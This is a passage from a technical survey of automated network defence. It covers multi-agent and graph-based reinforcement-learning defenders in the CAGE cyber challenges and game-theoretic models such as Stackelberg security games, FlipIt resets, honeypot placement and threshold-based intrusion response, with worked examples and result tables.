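| PPO retrained in one setting after another (8th) | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Single tuned PPO network (10th) | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| PPO that chose an action, then a target (14th) | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

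Swapping two servers tripled the losses of the second-placed entry. Wolk and colleagues suspect this happened because the right decoy depends on a host's operating system, so the defender was now placing the wrong ones. A simple rule that only used Restore scored within a few percent of its original result on all three networks. Wolk and colleagues consider such swaps unlikely in practice because operators usually know what each machine is. They expect real mismatches to look more like the extra routes, which did much less harm.

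Network size causes a separate problem when one policy controls every defender. Suppose a single policy chose the actions of all five CAGE 4 defenders, and each defender could analyse, clean, restore or place a decoy on any of its hosts. Four defenders have up to 16 hosts each, which gives each of them up to 64 actions, and the fifth has up to 48 hosts and 192 actions. The policy would have to choose among 64⁴ × 192 combinations at each step, or about 3.2 billion, and one more host in a 16-host zone would add about 200 million. Five separate policies would need only 448 outputs in total, and the extra host would add four.

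### Teams of defenders

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the decentralised POMDP, the usual model for such a team. Each defender i has its own policy πᵢ and chooses an action uᵢ based on its local observations. The next state depends on the joint action u = (u₁, …, u₅), and all the defenders receive the same reward R(s, u). The aim of training is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. Research on cooperative defence of office networks is recent. *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced CyMARL, to its developers' knowledge the first training environment for this kind of defence.

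The shared reward makes it hard for a defender to learn which of its actions helped. If the headquarters defender in CAGE 4 places a useful decoy on the same step that a user in Operational Zone A fails to work during that zone's mission, its learning program records a loss of ten points. Such coincidences average out over many episodes, but they slow learning. The other four defenders' policies also change during training, so a response that worked early on may stop working later.

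A common remedy is to share information between agents during training but have each agent make its own decisions in use. The actors use the critic only during training, so designers can show it the true state of the whole network while each actor sees only its own alerts. The critic can then attribute the loss to the other zone. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) trained one team this way and another whose critics saw only what the actors saw. Neither did as well as their best hierarchical team.

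Dudman and Bull tried giving each defender its own reward, based on the change in its segment's health. Health fell with each attacker session and each unreliable service, and services on operational machines counted double. They also stopped sending observations to a defender while it was carrying out an action. CAGE 4 silently replaces anything a busy defender requests with Sleep, so the defender would otherwise learn from actions that never ran.

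Ordinary PPO defenders did much worse with these two changes. The team averaged −6,300 on the official CAGE 4 score, compared with −2,825 for PPO with the original shared reward and −6,650 for doing nothing. The new reward did not count whether staff could reach services on other machines, and Dudman and Bull think this omission and the large number of actions kept the defenders from learning what the challenge required. The same two changes worked much better in their own design, described below, which has only five actions.

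### Master policies and sub-tasks

A hierarchy of policies reduces the number of options at each decision. In Singh and colleagues' H-MARL, each of the five defenders has a master policy that picks a sub-task and three lower policies that carry out the sub-tasks.

On each step, the defender first adds new alerts to a stored record, because the standard observation does not include earlier ones. The record also holds two stronger signs of compromise, which are malicious files on a host and the address of any host that has contacted a decoy. The master policy considers only what kinds of sign are present. In the published diagram, it chooses Investigate when there are no signs, Recover when there are signs on a host, and Control Traffic when there are signs in network traffic. The chosen sub-policy then selects the action and its target. Investigate can analyse a host or place a decoy, Recover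 can remove processes or restore the host, and Control Traffic can block or allow traffic between zones. Each sub-policy is given a filtered observation. Recover's, for example, shows the hosts with clear signs of compromise but not every alert in the zone. In a zone of 16 hosts, the master chooses among three options and Recover among 32.

Singh and colleagues train the policies in two phases. In the first, they train the sub-policies with PPO while hand-written rules act as the master. H-MARL Expert keeps these rules as its master. In the second phase, they freeze the sub-policies and train a new master to choose among them, which gives H-MARL Meta. They also tried to train both levels together from scratch.

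H-MARL Expert was the best of their defenders, with an average score of −129.53. The learned master and a team of PPO defenders with no hierarchy both scored roughly −182. The learned master trained three to five times faster, but it started with sub-policies already trained in the first phase. The results therefore support dividing the task more than they support learning the division. Hand-written rules for the top level are preferable where someone can write good ones, and Singh and colleagues recommend the learned master for settings where such rules are hard to define.

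A selector at the top can also cause large losses by choosing the wrong specialist. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, by making them do nothing on half of their turns. Against the slower Meander, the selector in the winning CAGE 2 entry chose the specialist for B-line. In the worst case, the entry's losses were about 21 times as large as before the slowdown.

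### Policies that read the network as a graph

Teams and hierarchies reduce the number of options, but a policy inside them can still have one input slot per host. King and colleagues removed these slots by giving their defender, which Rice and colleagues call KEEP, a graph as input. Hosts, subnets, network connections and files are nodes, and edges join related nodes. Each node has a list of features, such as a host's operating system or whether it is a server. When the defender analyses a host and finds a suspicious file, the file becomes a new node attached to that host.

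A graph neural network then lets connected nodes exchange information. In each round, every node i replaces its list of numbers hᵢ with

hᵢ′ = σ( W · average(hᵢ and hⱼ for every neighbour j) + b )

where W and b are learned weights, the same for every node, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. (The actual average gives nodes different weights according to how many neighbours they have.)

Three machines in a row, A–B–C, with an alert on A only, have starting values of 1, 0 and 0. With plain averaging alone, A has 0.5, B has 0.33 and C has 0 after one round. After the second round C has 0.17, so its value now reflects an alert two links away. If a fourth machine joins next to C, the same calculation applies to it and needs no new weights.

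KEEP runs two rounds and then passes each host's numbers through one more small network, also shared by all hosts, to score every action on that host. It converts the scores of all hosts together into probabilities. In CAGE 2, with ten actions per host, 13 hosts give 130 scores and 14 hosts give 140. Blocking traffic is an action on a pair of subnets, so KEEP scores it by multiplying the two subnets' numbers element by element and passing the result through a final layer. PPO trains the whole model in the usual way.

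With only two rounds, a host's score cannot depend on an emergency elsewhere in the network. King and colleagues call this the naive version. Their attention version, which they entered in CAGE 4, also computes a summary of the whole network, using learned weights to emphasise some hosts over others. It attaches this summary to every host before scoring.

Symes Thompson and colleagues reach the same flexibility without edges. Their defender receives a plain list of hosts and processes it with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which every item can draw on every other. It picks a type of action and, separately, a target. The probability of targeting host i is

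P(i) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here kᵢ is a list of d numbers computed from host i, and q is a similar list that represents the defender. Adding hosts only adds terms to the sum.

In Dudman and Bull's TERLA, a set of extensions to PPO, the policy chooses an action and a fixed rule chooses the host. TERLA condenses the graph of a network segment into 70 numbers, whatever the segment's size. The policy then chooses among five actions: do nothing, analyse the least compromised host, or clean, restore or place a decoy on the most compromised one. The rule ranks hosts with both a malicious process and a malicious connection as the most compromised, then those with only a malicious process, then those with only a malicious connection, and takes the first match. This design keeps the policy small and easy to understand, but the policy cannot learn that a particular server matters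 more than a laptop with the same alerts.

### The CAGE 4 competition

CAGE 4 was the main public test of these ideas. The challenge was meant specifically to show how well multi-agent learning works in an enterprise network, according to *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the organisers and several entrants. Entrants had from 20 February to 10 May 2024 to compete (TTCP, 2024).

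*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports that hand-written defenders won, which was the principal finding of the organisers' evaluation. According to the paper, the successful rules requested only valid actions, filtered the alerts, followed the traffic policy of each mission phase, and used Remove and Restore selectively. The learned teams did not reliably learn these behaviours.

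Some of these habits are easier to write down than to learn. The observation in CAGE 4 lists the subnets that the defender should currently be blocking. A person who has read the documentation can turn that list into a one-line rule, but a learning program has to discover from a noisy shared penalty that those bits matter.

KEEP came fifth overall and first among the entries that did not rely on hand-written rules. King and colleagues report that the organisers blamed the weakness of the other learned teams mainly on the random layouts. KEEP could already handle these and needed only minor changes for the new actions. King and colleagues trained five copies independently, one per defender. The copy defending the largest area learned to analyse hosts more often, and the other four mostly enforced firewall rules. They also gave the eight-bit messages a fixed format, with two bits per subnet.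 One bit indicated whether any host there was compromised, and the other distinguished "nothing to report" from no message.

The table compares average scores over 500-step episodes against the standard scripted attacker. H-MARL and TERLA appeared after the competition.

| Defender | Average score | What people wrote by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | – |
| Five PPO agents, trained by Dudman and Bull | −2,825 | Nothing beyond the standard setup |
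| TERLA, five separate agents | −2,773 | Rule for choosing the target |
| TERLA, one agent used five times | −2,048 | Rule for choosing the target |
| KEEP | −193.68 | Graph features and message format |
| H-MARL Meta | about −182 | Sub-tasks and stored alerts |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | The same, plus rules for choosing the sub-task |

Rice and colleagues later reproduced the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert to within 2.5 points. The gap between the two teams of ordinary PPO agents is more surprising. Dudman and Bull's team lost 2,825 points, while Singh and colleagues' team scored about the same as H-MARL Meta. If Singh and colleagues' PPO agents also had the stored alerts, those could account for much of the difference. Dudman and Bull trained for only about 2,000 episodes, but their PPO agents had stopped improving well before the end. The gap is far larger than any gain that either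 group reports over its own baseline, so TERLA's improvement over a weak baseline does not show that it would improve a strong one.

In Dudman and Bull's experiment, the five separate TERLA agents did no better than PPO, since a difference of 52 points is well within the noise of 100 episodes. They were much less intrusive, however, acting on 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. The single agent was clearly better than both, probably because it learned from all five segments at once. Dudman and Bull did not test the targeting rule without the graph network, so the rule may account for most of the improvement. They also left out the messages between defenders and the blocking of traffic, which the winning rules used.

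### Transfer to networks not seen in training

The shared TERLA agent's result shows that one policy can handle segments of different sizes. It does not show whether a policy can defend an unfamiliar network, because the agent had trained on every segment it later defended. King and colleagues tested this in the abstract simulator Yawning Titan. They trained each defender on one random network for five million steps, then tested it on 50 new random networks of the same size, with the attacker's rules unchanged. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host.

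| Defender | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one slot per host | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph network with a fixed order of hosts | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| KEEP, naive version | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| KEEP, attention version | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The defender in the second row also reads the graph, but then joins the hosts' numbers into one long list in a fixed order. It failed on new networks, so using a graph as input is not enough, and the output must also treat all hosts alike. The naive version barely beat the ordinary network at 10 hosts. King and colleagues suspect that small training networks are too uniform to teach a general policy. When they moved the defenders trained on 40 hosts to networks of other sizes, the attention version remained nearly perfect up to 50 hosts and then declined faster than the naive one.

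On the original CAGE 2 network, the attention version scored −60.1 in total, below the fixed-order version's −57.3 and the competition winner's −54.6. When King and colleagues shuffled the order of the hosts, the scores of both flexible versions changed by less than 2%, while the fixed-order version's score fell to −1,951, about what random actions would score. Adding or removing a single host made little difference to the attention version, but both flexible versions did worse with eight more staff computers. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) found a similar trade-off with another graph-based defender, which coped with altered CAGE networks without further training but did worse than policies trained for each one.

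Symes Thompson and colleagues also trained defenders in two settings. In the static setting, the defender trained on a single random network, and only the attacker's entry point changed. In the random setting, it trained on a new network in every episode. An ordinary neural network trained with PPO learned well in the static setting but struggled in the random one, while the transformer did about equally well in both. They then tested the transformers from the random setting on 1,000 networks of each size. Throughout, they used the same attacker and 100-step episodes, and the defender could either restore a host or make it harder to compromise.

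Their scores give the percentage of hosts that stayed clean, and all nine averages lie between 92.8 and 97.6. This makes the results look more uniform than they are, because one compromised host is a tenth of a small network but only a fortieth of a large one. Converted into the average number of compromised hosts, the results are:

| Trained on | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
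|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 20 hosts | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| 40 hosts | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Most transfers caused almost no loss in performance. But the defender trained on 20 hosts left nearly twice as many hosts compromised in the large networks as the other two did. The defender trained on 40 hosts had at least one very bad episode on a small network, in which only 16% of hosts were clean on average.

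This was also an easy setting for transfer. The defender always saw exactly which hosts were compromised and received no information about the connections between them. Restoring whichever host was compromised would work on a network of any shape. KEEP had a harder task in CAGE 2, where alerts are imperfect and some hosts matter far more than others, and adding eight computers to the network caused it problems. All of these networks were small for a large organisation, with at most about a hundred hosts. King and colleagues expect that bigger networks would need a faster implementation, and that engineers would still have to translate the simulator's simple actions into real security rules.

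## Game-theoretic defence against a reasoning attacker

The defenders described so far trained against attackers with fixed rules. A human attacker who notices that a defender always restores the same server first can attack a different one. Game theory models the attacker as a second player that has its own aims and chooses its actions based on what the defender is likely to do. Reinforcement learning against a script finds a policy that scores well against that script, while a game-theoretic method looks for one that limits the damage from any attacker the model allows.

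### Two servers and one guard

In a simple example with invented numbers, a defender has two servers and can guard only one. An attack on an unguarded server causes a loss of 10 on the first server and 4 on the second, while an attack on a guarded server causes no loss. The defender and attacker choose at the same time, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

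| Defender's loss | Attack the first | Attack the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the first | 0 | 4 |
| Guard the second | 10 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the defender always guards the first server, the attacker's best response is to attack the second, and the defender loses 4 every time. If the defender then moves its guard to the second server, the attacker switches to the first. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always wants to change.

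The defender does better by choosing at random with the right probabilities. If it guards the first server with probability p, its average loss is 10(1 − p) when the attacker goes for the first and 4p when the attacker goes for the second. A reasoning attacker picks whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14 ≈ 0.71

The average loss is then about 2.86 whichever server the attacker chooses. By the same reasoning, the attacker attacks the first server with a 29% chance and the second, which is worth less but usually unguarded, with a 71% chance. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

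Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does than equilibrium play when the opponent responds to it optimally. Always guarding the first server has an exploitability of 4 − 2.86 = 1.14. Choosing the server by a fair coin toss has a higher exploitability, 5 − 2.86 = 2.14, so randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomizing at all.

An equilibrium defender loses more against a weak opponent than a defender trained against that opponent does. Suppose a scripted attacker targets the first server 90% of the time. A defender trained against this script would learn to always guard the first server and would lose 0.4 on average, while the equilibrium defender would still lose 2.86. The trained defender would look about seven times as good on a benchmark that used this script, but its loss would rise to 4 if the attacker switched to the second server.

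### Committing to a strategy the attacker can study

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after observing it. This model suits a defender whose habits an attacker can study. The defender commits to probabilities but keeps each individual choice secret. An attacker gains nothing by learning that the defender guards the first server 71% of the time. If the attacker could see which server was guarded before each attack, they would always attack the other one, and the defender's best option would be to guard the first server and lose 4.

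*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) analyses a broad class of security games, in which a defender with limited resources covers some of its targets. In the Stackelberg model, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it before acting. Los Angeles International Airport used a program based on this model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals used another to assign marshals to flights. In zero-sum games, the defender's best commitment is the same as its equilibrium strategy. The two can differ in other security games, but Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best commitment is still an equilibrium strategy if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. The defender then does not need to know whether the attacker is watching. This result does not hold when the attacker can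 hit several targets at once, as an intruder spreading through a network often does.

The defender can also gain from knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose that in the two-server game the attacker values both servers equally, while the defender's losses stay at 10 and 4. If the defender commits to guarding the first server 51% of the time, the second becomes a slightly easier target, and the defender's average loss drops to 2.04. But if the attacker mainly wants the first server, the average loss is 4.9. Guarding the first server 71% of the time holds the average loss to 2.86 whatever the attacker wants, so it is safer when the attacker's aims are uncertain. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that defenders generally do not know those aims exactly, and that attackers may not respond optimally.

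Recent work applies the model to computer networks. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) treats the choice of detector settings as a game. It shows that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist and that finding the best setting to commit to is computationally hard. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the attacker already has a foothold. The defender commits to where to place detectors, and the attacker plans its best sequence of steps towards a critical machine.

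### FlipIt and the timing of resets

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) points out that a Stackelberg game with one commitment and one response leaves out the long contest that follows a stealthy break-in. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models that contest. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move carries a penalty. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time it controls the resource minus its average move penalty over time. The defender might move by reinstalling software on a schedule, without waiting for an alert.

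Suppose an attack costs the attacker the equivalent of five days of control, and the defender resets the server every d days from a random starting point. An attacker who does not know the schedule keeps control for d/2 days on average, so attacking costs more than it gains if the defender resets more often than every ten days. An attacker who can discover when the last reset happened will strike just after the next one and keep control for almost d days. To deter this attacker, the defender must reset more often than every five days. A five-day schedule uses up 10% of the server's value if each reset costs the defender the equivalent of half a day of control, but it costs more than the server is worth if each reset costs the equivalent of six days. van Dijk and colleagues conclude that designers should make resets cheap, and they see great potential in virtual machines.

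The other defence is irregular timing. If the intervals between resets follow an exponential distribution, knowing the time since the last reset does not help an attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an attacker who learns the time of each reset can then do no better than attack at regular intervals. In their experiments, adding a fixed minimum wait before each random interval worked better than the exponential distribution alone. They left open which timing is best against an adaptive attacker. *QFlip* (2019) used reinforcement learning to find adaptive strategies.

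Real systems have more than one resource, and *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), one version of *FlipThem* requires the attacker to take all the resources and another requires only one. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders. The basic game ignores alerts, so it helps a defender decide how often to reset a machine that shows no sign of trouble, but not how to respond when signs appear.

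### Honeypots

A honeypot is a monitored decoy, and the fake services in the CAGE challenges are simple honeypots. A defender can maintain only a few, and a capable attacker knows that some of the machines it finds may be fake. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes the usual formulation, a zero-sum game on an attack graph, which maps the routes an attacker could take between machines. The equilibrium gives the probability of placing a honeypot at each location. The two-server game has the same structure if guarding a server means putting a honeypot on the route to it.

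The defender's benefit depends on how much the attacker knows. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (2023) studies a network whose connections change over time, and finds that the defender benefits more when the attacker fails to anticipate the changes.

The defender's knowledge is limited too. A zero-day, a flaw that only the attacker knows about, opens a route missing from the defender's graph. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (Sayed, 2023) calculates where such routes would most affect the placement of honeypots, then adjusts the placement in three ways. These games quickly become hard to solve as the graph grows. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes one group that turned to a heuristic for this reason.

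### When both players see only part of the network

The most general of these models is the partially observable stochastic game, which extends the POMDP to two players. The attacker's action, which a POMDP folds into the transition probabilities, now appears separately:

s′ ~ P( · | s, a_att, a_def)

The next state s′ depends on the current state s and both players' actions, and each player has its own observations and policy. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses a zero-sum version of this game for an enterprise network, with a state that records each machine's configuration, vulnerabilities, privileges and defences. In *CyGym* (2025), the attacker starts without knowing the network, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from, which is a strong assumption for a real intrusion.

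Games of this kind are much harder to solve than POMDPs because the defender needs a belief about the network and also about what the attacker believes, which in turn depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes. A common simplification is to assume the attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts and past actions. The attacker can then work out the defender's belief exactly, which removes the chain of beliefs about beliefs.

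### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) makes this simplification and then reduces the game much further, to three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and the end of the game. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender decides when to take each of seven actions, in a fixed order from the least to the most disruptive. At every step, each player either continues or takes its next action, known in the theory as a stop.

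| Defender's action | Actions left | Penalty if there is no intrusion | Reward during an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke user certificates | 7 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Block suspicious IP addresses | 6 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Drop traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time | 5 to 2 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 4 to 10 |
| Block all traffic at the gateway | 1 | 2.00 | 20 |

The defender also loses one point for every step it lets an intrusion continue. Each action it takes raises the chance that the intrusion ends on a later step, from 1 in 14 at the start to 1 in 2 when only the last action remains.

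With only two states before the end, the defender's belief is a single number b, the probability that an intrusion is in progress. After each observation o, a count of alerts weighted by priority, it updates b as in the POMDP, but with a new term for the attacker's strategy, π_A:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′) · Σₛ Σₐ π_A(a | s, b) · P(s′ | s, a, d) · b(s)

Here d is the defender's last action, a is the attacker's, and η rescales the results as before. The same burst of alerts is stronger evidence of an intrusion when the attacker is more likely to start one. If the defender is wrong about the attacker's strategy, its belief will be wrong too, even if its model of the alerts is perfect.

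#### Why the best strategy is a threshold

In the earlier example of one host with two alerts, the defender restored the host once its belief passed one third. That calculation assumed a fixed loss from waiting. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a single server, a threshold still applies when waiting has lasting consequences.

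Any plan for the defender, such as waiting for two more steps and then restoring the server, has one expected loss if the server is clean and another if it is compromised. The plan's expected loss is therefore a straight-line function of the defender's belief that the server is compromised, and so is the expected loss from restoring now. If restoring now is best at beliefs of 50% and 90%, it must also be best at every belief in between. A plan that was better at 70% would also have to be better at 50% or 90%, because two straight lines can cross only once. Restoring is also best at 100%, because in this model leaving a compromised server alone for one step causes a greater loss than restoring it. The beliefs at which the defender should restore the server therefore form one unbroken range that ends at 100%, and the lower end of that range is the threshold.

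Against any fixed attacker strategy, Hammar and Stadler's defender has a best response that sets a threshold for how sure it must be of an intrusion before taking each of its seven actions. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up its actions. It revokes certificates on fairly weak suspicion but blocks the gateway only when it is surer of an intrusion. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler checked this assumption with measurements from 23,000 time steps, and almost all of the about 72 million inequalities they tested held.

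The attacker's best response also has thresholds, but these apply to the probability that the defender is about to act. If that probability is too high, an attacker outside the network stays out and one already inside leaves. This result requires a defender that becomes more likely to act as its belief rises and always acts when certain.

*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) studies defenders that keep changing a system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It proves that, at equilibrium, these defenders also act when their belief passes a threshold.

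#### Finding the thresholds by fictitious play

The thresholds reduce the search from all possible policies to 7 numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker. But best responses alone do not lead to an equilibrium. In the two-server game, players who keep switching to their best response cycle endlessly. The defender guards the first server, the attacker attacks the second, the defender moves to the second, and the attacker returns to the first. Fictitious play has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In a zero-sum game like this one, the averages settle at the equilibrium probabilities.

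Hammar and Stadler combine the two ideas in an algorithm called threshold fictitious self-play, or T-FP:

1. Both players start with random thresholds.
2. The algorithm looks for the defender's best response to the attacker's current strategy. It nudges all the thresholds up or down at random, simulates a game, simulates another with the nudges reversed, and moves the thresholds in the better direction. It does this 50 times.
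3. It does the same for the attacker.
4. It adds each result to that player's list of past best responses. The player's new strategy is to draw a set of thresholds at random from its list.
5. It estimates exploitability and repeats the process until the estimate is close to zero.

The algorithm blurs its thresholds slightly so that small nudges are informative. With a threshold of 50%, the defender acts about 2% of the time at a belief of 45% and about 98% of the time at 55%.

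The strategies it finds are randomised, as the theory predicts for a game in which the defender cannot be sure of the game's state. The attacker sees the defender's belief, so it could exploit any single threshold it knew. At equilibrium, the defender is worst off when its belief is about 25%. Hammar and Stadler explain that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but that at higher beliefs the defender may use up its actions before the attack begins.

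#### Results in emulation

Hammar and Stadler built an emulated network of 31 devices that ran real services and the widely used intrusion detection system Snort. Simulated clients arrived continually and set off false alerts. During an intrusion, the attacker ran commands drawn at random from a list of scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits for known flaws. The researchers measured how many alerts occurred with and without an intrusion, used those measurements in a simulator to train strategies, and then tested the strategies on the emulated network. Each of the four training runs took about 5 hours in the simulator, plus 12 hours of tests on the emulated network.

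They compared T-FP with two simple rules. One took the next defensive action whenever there was any alert, and the other did so after Snort had dropped 100 packets. As the attacker updated its strategy, both rules did worse, while the T-FP defender improved. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (about 60 seconds) against T-FP and three steps (about 90 seconds) against the Snort rule. T-FP blocked the most attack traffic, but the Snort rule blocked slightly less client traffic than T-FP. Intrusions lasted almost no time against the rule that reacted to any alert, but only because it tended to use up all its actions, including blocking the gateway, before an intrusion began.

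T-FP scored almost as well in emulation as in the simulator. It also approached equilibrium much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that does not use thresholds. The comparison with Snort is less informative, because the 100-packet rule was only one way to turn Snort's output into a response, and a careful administrator might have written a better one. But the attacker apparently learned by playing against T-FP, so one trained against the Snort rule might have done better against it.

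The attacker could adapt only its timing. It could not switch to quieter tools after learning which commands raised alerts, and the defender could not choose which machine to isolate. Hammar and Stadler list a wider choice of actions as future work. They did not test the strategies on the real infrastructure, for safety reasons. A later version of the paper, in Hammar's thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), uses the same stopping game.

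### Learning when the model may be wrong

T-FP assumes that both players have the right model of the network. In conjectural online learning, each player instead has a set of candidate models, and the true one may not be among them. Hammar and colleagues motivate this approach with the NotPetya malware, which spread worldwide in 2017. Its purpose was destruction, but researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware.

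At each step, the defender does the following:

1. It observes the alerts and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidate models that predicted them well.
2. It draws one model at random according to these probabilities. In the same way, it draws a guess of how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
3. It works out what an attacker of that kind would do under that model.
4. It simulates its own options a few steps ahead, a form of the search methods covered in the next-but-one section, and takes the first action of the best sequence.

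If the true model stays constant, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that best predict the observations, even if none of them is correct. In one simulation, attacks always succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates up to 80% and settled on the best fit within that range. The players are in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when each responds as well as it can, given its conjectures and planning horizon, and those conjectures fit the observations as closely as possible. This matches an ordinary equilibrium if the best-fitting models predict the observations exactly and the players can plan infinitely far ahead. The process may never settle, and Hammar and colleagues give an example where no steady state exists.

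They also prove a bound on how far the planned strategy can be from optimal:

error after planning ≤ 2γ^ℓ ÷ (1 − γ) × error of the starting strategy

Here ℓ is the number of steps the defender looks ahead and γ is the discount factor. The bound assumes that the conjectures correctly predict the game for those ℓ steps, the assumption the method was designed to relax. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and one step of lookahead, it allows an error of up to 198 times that of the starting strategy. The multiplier falls below 1 only with more than 500 steps of lookahead, and computing time grows exponentially with ℓ.

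The experiments are more encouraging. In simulation, a defender with two candidates for the attacker's planning horizon found the right one after 5 steps. The defender lost more when its guess was further from the truth. The method took between 7 and 195 minutes to converge, depending on the number of candidates, while ordinary fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes. Hammar and colleagues caution that these times are not directly comparable, because the two methods are designed to find different equilibria.

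They also tested the method on a digital twin (an emulated copy of a particular network) with 64 servers. At first, 30% of the attacker's traffic and 10% of client traffic produced medium-priority alerts, so such an alert was evidence of an attack. Halfway through, the two percentages swapped, and the same alert became evidence against one. The defender adapted. It let through about as much client traffic as a Snort rule that blocked only traffic triggering high-priority alerts, and stopped about as much attack traffic as one that blocked traffic triggering medium-priority alerts.

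The test was easier than the case the theory addresses, because the attacker attacked on every step and never adapted, and the defender's two candidate models were the true alert patterns before and after the change. It showed that the defender could recognise which of two known situations it was in, but not how it would cope with one its designers had not foreseen. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) applies the idea to a language model, which revises its estimate of the attacker's tactics when the alerts differ from its predictions.

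### How far the guarantee extends

An equilibrium strategy limits the defender's losses only if the model includes the attacker's real options and the defender's real losses. Suppose the two-server network has a third server that the defender forgot to model, and an attack on it causes a loss of 6. The attacker can cause that loss every time, whereas a defender who knew about all three servers could have held the average loss to about 3.9. Misjudging how well an action works also increases losses. If guarding a server stops only 80% of attacks, a defender who follows the 71% rule loses about 4.3 on average. The best strategy in that case is to guard the first server 82% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 3.4.

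Designers can allow for uncertainty about the attacker by making pessimistic assumptions. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy works at least as well against an attacker who makes mistakes or knows less than the model assumes. This supports assuming an all-seeing attacker, as Hammar and Stadler do. But pessimism about what the attacker knows does not compensate for attack options missing from the model. If an attacker finds an exploit that produces no alerts, the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way will not rise, and no threshold on that belief will help. Designers can reduce the problem by measuring alerts on an emulated network, by checking which missing routes would matter most, as Sayed does, or by letting the defender revise its model.

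Solving the game exactly is also impractical in most cases. Hammar and colleagues report that an exact method did not converge on the game with several servers. Large games need approximations, such as double oracle, which starts with a few strategies and keeps adding best responses. Researchers then estimate exploitability by training an attacker against the finished defender. If that attacker is weak, the estimate will be too low, and the defender may wrongly appear close to equilibrium. T-FP is less vulnerable to this error because its attacker has only 14 thresholds to search, but it keeps the search small by reducing a network of 31 devices to a single fact, whether an intrusion is in progress.

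## Training defenders against attackers that also learn

Hammar and Stadler could approach an equilibrium because their two players had only 21 thresholds to set between them. A CAGE 2 defender chooses among 145 actions at every step, so it has too many possible policies to list, let alone test against every possible attack. For games of this size, researchers combine reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against a given set of opponents, with game theory, which determines which opponents to include and how often the policy should meet each one.

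### Why taking turns is not enough

The simplest scheme is alternating training. A researcher trains a defender against some attacker, freezes the defender, trains a new attacker against it, freezes that attacker, trains a new defender, and so on. Each run has a fixed opponent, which makes learning more stable. But each new policy only has to beat the latest opponent, so it can lose its ability to beat earlier ones, and the two sides may cycle through the same few strategies indefinitely.

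*Competitive RL for ACO*, a Royal Military College of Canada thesis on autonomous cyber operations, describes such a cycle in CybORG. Its network is a reduced version of CAGE 2 with five hosts to protect, and its episodes last 12 steps. The attacker's score is the defender's loss, with penalties like those of CAGE 2. The cycle starts when the attacker has just exploited the operational server and has an ordinary user's rights there:

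1. The attacker learns to escalate to root on the next step.
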